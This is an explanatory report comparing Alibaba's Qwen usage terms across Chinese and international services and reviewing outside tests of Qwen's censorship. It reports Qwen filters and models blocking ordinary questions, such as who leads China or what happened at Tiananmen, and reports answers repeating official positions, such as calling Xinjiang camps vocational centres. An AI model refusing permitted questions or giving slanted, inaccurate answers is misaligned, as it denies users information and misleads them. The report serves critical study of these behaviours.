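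Alibaba's governance page repeats six of the policy's items under "Prohibited Uses of Qwen", including the one on emotions. It also repeats three of the policy's high-risk areas. It omits the bans on weapons, drugs and academic dishonesty, and adds that Alibaba restricts photorealistic depictions of children where they may enable misuse. A passage on enforcement names "the Qwen model", presumably by mistake for the company, as the party that investigates violations and takes legal action. The page applies to "Qwen products and service" without naming Qwen Chat, and the quoted Qwen Chat terms mention only the Usage Policy. No link from Qwen Chat to the page has been found.

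### Does the policy cover downloaded models?

The English policy's stated scope also includes commercial and non-commercial use of Alibaba's "open-source models". Alibaba publishes the weights (the numerical values a model learns in training) of many Qwen models so that people can run them on their own computers. According to company figures in Fortune (2026), Alibaba has released more than 460 models, and people downloaded its open-weight models more than 3 billion times in six months.

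Most Qwen weights come with the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute them, including for profit. However, *RankLLM* (2026), a paper on ranking language models, lists one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, under a Qwen research licence.

Chae and colleagues argue that usage policies conflict with licences of this kind. Section 2 of Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without limiting the purpose, and Section 4 sets out the conditions for redistribution. In their view this leaves no room for a separate list of banned uses. (They also cite Section 9 as showing that nobody needs to accept the licence, but that section is about warranties and support. The argument works without it.)

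They have two further objections. The first is that users may have no real chance to notice the usage policy, and American courts have been reluctant to enforce terms in that situation. They examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, as of 11 January 2026. Qwen models made up 19.2 percent of the sample, and neither their model cards (the description pages) nor their licences referred to the policy. The second, practical objection is that a developer usually can't see what people do with weights on their own machines.

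This is convincing for someone who downloads a model from Hugging Face and has no other dealings with Alibaba. It is less convincing for someone who also has a Qwen Chat account, because that person has agreed to follow the Usage Policy, which extends to open-source models. Alibaba could arguably close the account over something the user did with downloaded weights, even if the Apache licence permitted it. No example of Alibaba doing this has been found.

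The rules for the same model can also differ between Qwen Chat and a downloaded copy. A developer who trains a rival chatbot on Qwen Chat's answers breaches the terms, but Qwen models released under the Apache licence can be downloaded and their answers used for the same purpose without breaching that licence.

Alibaba has used more restrictive arrangements before. Under Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen LICENSE AGREEMENT*, an earlier licence for the weights, using or distributing the material counted as acceptance. Alibaba Cloud's *AIGC模型开源特别条款*, special terms for certain open-source generative models, expressly supplement the open-source licence. They describe the models as intended for learning and non-commercial purposes, and they place disputes under Chinese law and before a court in Hangzhou. Those terms do not mention Qwen, but they show that Alibaba has attached extra conditions to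 an open-source licence elsewhere. It apparently has not done so for most Qwen weights, so the Usage Policy's claim to cover them looks more like a statement of expectations than an enforceable restriction.

### The rules side by side

| Subject | Chinese app (Tongyi agreement and Qianwen usage policy) | Qwen Chat terms | English Usage Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | Bans opposing the constitution's basic principles, subversion and harm to the nation's honour | Bans any content for political campaigns | No specific rule; bans disinformation |
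| National security | Bans content that endangers China's | Bans compromising it, without naming a country | No specific rule; bans interference with critical systems |
| Minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent and company | Not allowed | Allowed with parental consent |
| Commercial use | Agreement requires permission; later policy treats it as normal | Not among the eleven forbidden acts | Policy applies to it, so presumably allowed |
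| Competing models | Banned without permission; possibly a ban on training any model | Banned, along with products of similar function | No specific rule; bans "model scraping" |
| Reports to authorities | Company may report users and submit their records | No clause found | No specific rule; mentions "legal action" |
| Applicable law | Chinese law | Unknown | None named |

The Qwen Chat column has no reporting clause, but this is only weak evidence that Alibaba would not report a user. Companies are often legally required to disclose data regardless of their terms. In its separate agreement, Qwen Cloud reserves the right to report activity it considers a breach of its terms or of the law "in any jurisdiction", so Alibaba is willing to put such a clause in an international contract.

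### Three requests

The Chinese agreement bans defaming heroes and martyrs or distorting their deeds, and a satire that mocks a revolutionary martyr would probably do both. A satire of officials who exploit a martyr's memory is a harder case, because Alibaba would have to decide whether it also dishonours the martyr. The Qianwen policy does not mention martyrs, but it bans illegal content in general, so the result is the same.

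Neither English text protects martyrs as a class. Under the Qwen Chat terms, the satire could be banned only if Alibaba considers it "inherently disrespectful" or the prompt offensive. Most good satire is disrespectful, so the outcome could depend on how strict the moderator is. The English Usage Policy has no rule against disrespect and on its own would probably permit the piece. A user in mainland China must obey Chinese law in either case, because the Qwen Chat terms require compliance with applicable law.

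Qwen Chat, the international service, has stricter rules on local election leaflets than the Chinese service. Its terms forbid such a leaflet even if every word is true and the candidate is standing for a village council. Alibaba needs to make a judgement only if it wants to allow an exception. The English Usage Policy would allow an honest leaflet, so someone who read only that document would wrongly conclude that the leaflet was permitted.

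The Chinese documents do not specifically ban election material. Mainland China holds direct elections for the lowest levels of its people's congresses, so a user there could ask for a campaign leaflet. A leaflet that attacked the political system would violate the ban on opposing the constitution's basic principles. That ban would not cover a leaflet about street lighting, but Alibaba could still object that campaigning is not one of the personal purposes in the Tongyi agreement, or invoke a catch-all clause.

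Both Chinese documents forbid "improper" comment on disasters without defining the term. A joke about earthquake victims is easy to classify as improper, but a joke about a slow rescue effort is harder to classify because the text does not distinguish mocking victims from criticizing officials. A user who writes a sarcastic comment about a natural disaster can therefore tell that the subject is sensitive, but not whether the comment is forbidden.

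The two English documents have no rule on disasters. Alibaba could apply Qwen Chat's ban on disrespectful content to the joke about the victims, but would have a much weaker case against the joke about the rescue. If the comment included an invented death toll, the misinformation bans in both documents could apply, and neither ban has an exception for humour.

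## What outsiders have found about the rules and the chatbots' behaviour

Outsiders have assessed Alibaba's terms and, separately, asked its chatbots sensitive questions. The most detailed scoring of the terms is in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academics at Stanford and several other universities rate how much AI companies disclose.

### Alibaba's transparency score

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 one-point indicators, ranging from the data behind a model to the rules for its users. The team published each indicator's question, the conditions for earning the point and an example of an adequate answer. Most companies submitted reports about themselves, but Alibaba did not, so the team compiled one on Qwen 3 from public material. An AI agent helped with the search, and people checked what it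 found.

The home page of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists Alibaba's score as 26. The mean was 41, the Chinese developer DeepSeek scored 32, and IBM had the highest score, 95. Alibaba might have scored higher if it had taken part, since companies that wrote their own reports did considerably better.

Alibaba lost many points on training data and usage figures but did better on the rules for users. The table shows the eight most relevant indicators, with the reasons Stanford CRFM gives in its report on the company.

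| Subject | Point? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | Yes | Terms or licences are public for the main distribution channels |
| Permitted and prohibited users | Yes | Qwen Chat excludes minors; the Apache licence excludes nobody |
| Permitted and prohibited uses | Yes | The Qwen Chat terms list them; the Apache licence has no restrictions |
| Enforcement methods | Yes | The Qwen Chat terms give examples |
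| Enforcement statistics | No | The team found none |
| Regional differences in policy | No | Alibaba Cloud's terms mention possible differences but do not explain them |
| Rules for the model's behaviour | No | The team found none |
| Protection for good-faith researchers | No | The team found none |

Alibaba's point for enforcement methods seems generous. To earn it, a company should make a reasonable attempt to describe how it detects, reviews and responds to violations. Alibaba got it for one sentence in the Qwen Chat terms, which says the company "may use automated detection and monitoring mechanisms". That sentence covers detection but not review or response. The English Usage Policy covers all three and would have been better evidence.

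The point for prohibited uses is fair by the team's criteria but easy to misread. The criteria require only a "rough characterization", so a company earns the point by publishing a list, however vague the items are. Qwen Chat's ban on compromising a nation's security counts as much as a precise rule would, even though it doesn't say which nation.

The zero for model behaviour is also fair, because Alibaba has published far fewer rules about what the model should answer than about what users may ask for. Its filing notice for the Chinese app describes filters but doesn't list the subjects they block.

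Alibaba's zero for researcher protection means only that the company said nothing about it. The team would have given the point to a company that stated it had no such protection, and the score is not evidence that Alibaba has threatened any researchers. A company can also earn the point for enforcement statistics by reporting that it doesn't enforce its policy at all.

The team scored regional differences fairly, but on narrow evidence. Its entries on terms and uses cite the Qwen Chat terms, Alibaba Cloud's international terms and the Apache licence, but not the Tongyi agreement. Reading that Chinese contract would have shown the team that the differences are large, but it probably would not have changed the score, because the company itself has to explain the differences or state that there are none.

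### What the filters block

A contract can't stop users from doing what it forbids. When a chatbot fails to answer, either a filter has blocked the question or answer, or the model has learned in training to decline. Training can also teach a model to recite an official position, which looks like an answer.

*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a paper by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues for a network-security conference in February 2026, studied only the filters. Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, in *Controlling information in the age of AI*, and China Media Project (2025), which researches Chinese media, looked mainly at the wording of answers. The technology site The Register also tested Qwen when Alibaba relaunched its app. The details of that test below come from Asianet Newsable's account of the article, because the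 original has not been found.

| Test | Date | Service or model | Language | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablove and colleagues | 9–16 March 2025 | Qwen-2.5-Max on Qwen Chat | English, simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese | 80 in each language, five times each |
| Reporters Without Borders | About July 2025 | "Qwen", version and site not stated | Mainly simplified Chinese; also English, French and Japanese | More than 100, on about 30 topics |
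| China Media Project | Published 3 October 2025 | Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Instruct | English, Chinese, Danish | One, three times in each language |
| The Register, via Asianet Newsable | November 2025 | Described as the new Qwen app | Apparently English | Three reported |

Ablove and colleagues built a program that typed questions into each chatbot's website. They also decrypted the traffic between their own browser and the company's server, which let them tell whether a filter had blocked something or the model itself had declined to answer. When Qwen Chat's filter blocked something, the server sent an error code showing that "data inspection" had failed and whether the problem was in the input or the output.

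The filters blocked 16 of the 80 questions in English (20 percent) at least once, 24 in simplified Chinese (30 percent) and 22 in traditional Chinese (28 percent). Of the five Chinese services in the study, only ByteDance's Doubao blocked fewer.

Qwen Chat's input filter blocked 33 questions on all five attempts, counting each language version separately, and it never blocked a question on only some attempts. The blocked questions included "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and one about "May 35th", a coded way of writing 4 June, the date of the crackdown. The output filter was less predictable, and only two questions triggered it on all five attempts.

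One exchange shows the difference between the filter and the model. Asked who the leader of China is, Qwen-2.5-Max gave an ordinary answer naming Xi Jinping, and the server sent it to the browser. The user saw only an error message warning that the output might contain inappropriate content. The model had evidently not been trained to refuse the question.

The researchers had also tried the services from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in February 2025, and Qwen Chat's input filter behaved the same way in all three places. Ablove and colleagues attribute such filters to Chinese law, but the Interim Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so the law doesn't easily explain why the filter also runs elsewhere. Alibaba may count Qwen Chat as one of those services, or may find it easier to run one filter for everybody, but researchers can't tell which from network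 traffic.

The study is a snapshot from March 2025 and does not cover trained refusals. Its method also appears to break the Qwen Chat ban on automated interaction, so the missing point for researcher protection matters in practice.

The Register asked Qwen three questions. Qwen gave a long and fairly candid answer about whether Alibaba Cloud is a security risk to Western companies, and conceded that the company's ties to China create potential risks. When asked whether Taiwan is a country, it replied that Taiwan is "an inalienable part of China". A request to describe the events in Tiananmen Square on 3 June 1989 triggered a "Content Security Warning" about the *input* text, so a filter probably stopped the request before the model wrote anything.

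That warning is almost identical to the one Ablove and colleagues saw on Qwen Chat eight months earlier. Either the Chinese app and the international site share a filter, or The Register was using Qwen Chat rather than the new app.

### What the models answer

Reporters Without Borders set its test accounts to New York and asked Qwen, DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie the same questions. None gave any information about Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in detention, and all three praised China's political system as superior to Western democracy.

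Qwen tended to give longer answers than DeepSeek, which refused more often. Qwen dismissed reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs in Xinjiang as "baseless speculation" and called the sites vocational training centres, as the Chinese government does. On press freedom, it gave China's rank in the group's 2024 index but added that the government guarantees freedom of expression.

These answers are good evidence of what a user may see but weaker evidence of the cause, because the group didn't examine the traffic. The stock reply about Liu could come from a filter or from the model, while the detailed text about Xinjiang more plausibly comes from training. The report also gives examples rather than refusal rates, so it doesn't show how often Qwen behaved this way.

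Reporters Without Borders asked all three companies about their data, their moderation and the similarity of their chatbots' answers to official positions. Only Alibaba replied. A spokesperson said the company was "actively working to explore and build governance capabilities", but did not answer the questions or mention the contracts or filters.

Running a downloaded model on one's own computer avoids Alibaba's filters, so any refusal must come from the model or the user's own set-up. This makes downloaded models better for studying the effects of training. *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), a Chinese-language review from the anoni.net community, reports a test that the company Interpretic AI ran in October 2026 on the downloadable Qwen3.8-27B. The company asked the model 145 political questions in Chinese, 113 of them politically sensitive. Another language model judged 98 of the answers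 to those 113 questions (87 percent) to be censored.

Interpretic also publishes a modified Qwen from which it says it has removed the censorship, so it has an interest in showing a large gap between the two models. On the modified model, the figure fell to 4 of 113. Interpretic did not disclose which model did the judging or whether people checked the verdicts. By 1 November, the reviewers had found no independent replication and no response from the Qwen team.

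Other research from 2026 found a similar pattern, though with less extreme figures. On 28 September, the German company Aleph Alpha published a benchmark of 967 sensitive topics. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers in 17 to 41 percent of cases. Otherwise they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused to answer. On 2 October, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reported researchers' finding that the freely available Qwen did not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong.

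### Does the language matter?

China Media Project asked Qwen aloud, three times each in Chinese, Danish and English, whether negative international opinion about China is a national security risk. In Chinese and Danish, the model answered at length that such opinion was not a risk in itself, but that China needed to manage it through state-led information. In English, it avoided the question all three times and recited official talking points. Alex Colville, who wrote up the test, suggests that the regulator and Alibaba may regard English speakers as a priority audience. That is possible, but nine answers to one question are weak evidence, and he calls the findings preliminary.

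Other tests point in different directions:

- Reporters Without Borders got almost identical results in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese.
- Ablove and colleagues found more filtering in Chinese. But the input filter also blocked two questions about disputed sovereignty in English that usually received full answers in Chinese.
- Leonard Lin tested the older Qwen 2 in June 2024 and got over 80 percent fewer refusals in Chinese than in English, as Willison (2024), in *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct*, reported.
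- A study in the journal PNAS Nexus in February 2026, which supplied Interpretic's questions, found that Chinese and non-Chinese models alike refused more often in Chinese.

Some of this disagreement comes from what the testers counted. If a model refuses in English but recites the government's position in Chinese, it will look freer in Chinese to a tester who counts only refusals, but less free to one who judges the content. The testers also used different model versions, and a chatbot's results combine the effects of its filter and its training. In May 2025, for example, SpeechMap, a public research project, found that the downloadable Qwen3 models widely censored criticism of China, most thoroughly in Chinese. Alibaba's commercial Qwen-Max returned many errors, which SpeechMap took as a sign of another layer of censorship in the service.

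A chatbot may favour Beijing even if nobody wrote a rule requiring it. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reported that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, also gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. Their developers had no evident reason to want this, so the likelier cause is the amount of state-influenced text in the Chinese writing used to train models. Such text presumably affects Qwen too, in addition to any deliberate training by Alibaba.

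### Lithuania's warning

Lithuania's State Security Department (VSD), an intelligence agency, has warned the public about DeepSeek and Qwen in an undated notice, *The use of Chinese artificial intelligence chatbots presents challenges*. VSD says the two chatbots give answers consistent with the Chinese government's ideology and may endanger personal data.

Almost all the specific evidence concerns DeepSeek. The agency cites a chat in which DeepSeek expressed hope that Lithuania would correct its mistakes towards China, echoing a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman. It also lists the data DeepSeek collects and describes a leak of more than a million items. Its only claim about Qwen is that the chatbot, like DeepSeek, avoids subjects such as Taiwanese independence and the Tiananmen protests, and it gives no questions, answers or dates for this claim.

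The other tests nevertheless support the claim about censorship well, at least for Tiananmen. On data, the agency says that Chinese law lets the government obtain what technology companies collect, but it says nothing about Qwen's own practices. Ablove and colleagues found that in March 2025 Qwen Chat sent user and session identifiers, language preferences and screen details to an Alibaba monitoring service in China. The main connection, which carried the answers, ran to servers in the United States. These findings are a reason for some caution, but they do not show that any government has read a Qwen user's conversations.

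### Do refusals follow from the written terms?

None of these studies can show that a refusal follows from Alibaba's terms. The error messages mention "inappropriate content" without citing a clause, and the questions Qwen Chat blocks often break none of its content rules on any ordinary reading. Asking who leads China, for example, is not campaigning, abuse or misinformation. Alibaba could try to invoke the catch-all clause about liability and harm, but that clause is so broad that it could justify almost any block, so it doesn't explain why particular questions are blocked.

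If the Chinese app refused a request that the Tongyi agreement forbids, that would be weak evidence that the agreement caused the refusal, because the same regulations influence both. An engineer who built a filter from the official list of illegal information would block much of what the agreement forbids without having read it. Alibaba also has a separate reason to train the model itself, because the security standard's threshold for clean output applies before any filtering.

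The detailed political bans are in the contract for the mainland app, but the tests where the product is clearly identified were run on Qwen Chat or downloadable models. The Register's test may be an exception, if it used the new app. All of these tests measured the chatbots' answers, not what happened to users' accounts. Alibaba publishes no enforcement statistics, so it is unknown how often the company punishes users for forbidden requests.

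A better test would use requests that the contract and Chinese regulation treat differently, such as the election leaflet and the satire of a martyr discussed earlier. The Qwen Chat terms specifically forbid only the leaflet, while Chinese regulation specifically forbids only the satire. If Qwen Chat wrote the leaflet and refused the satire, its behaviour would match Chinese regulation more closely than its own contract. Also running both requests on downloaded weights would help show whether the refusal came from the filter or the model.
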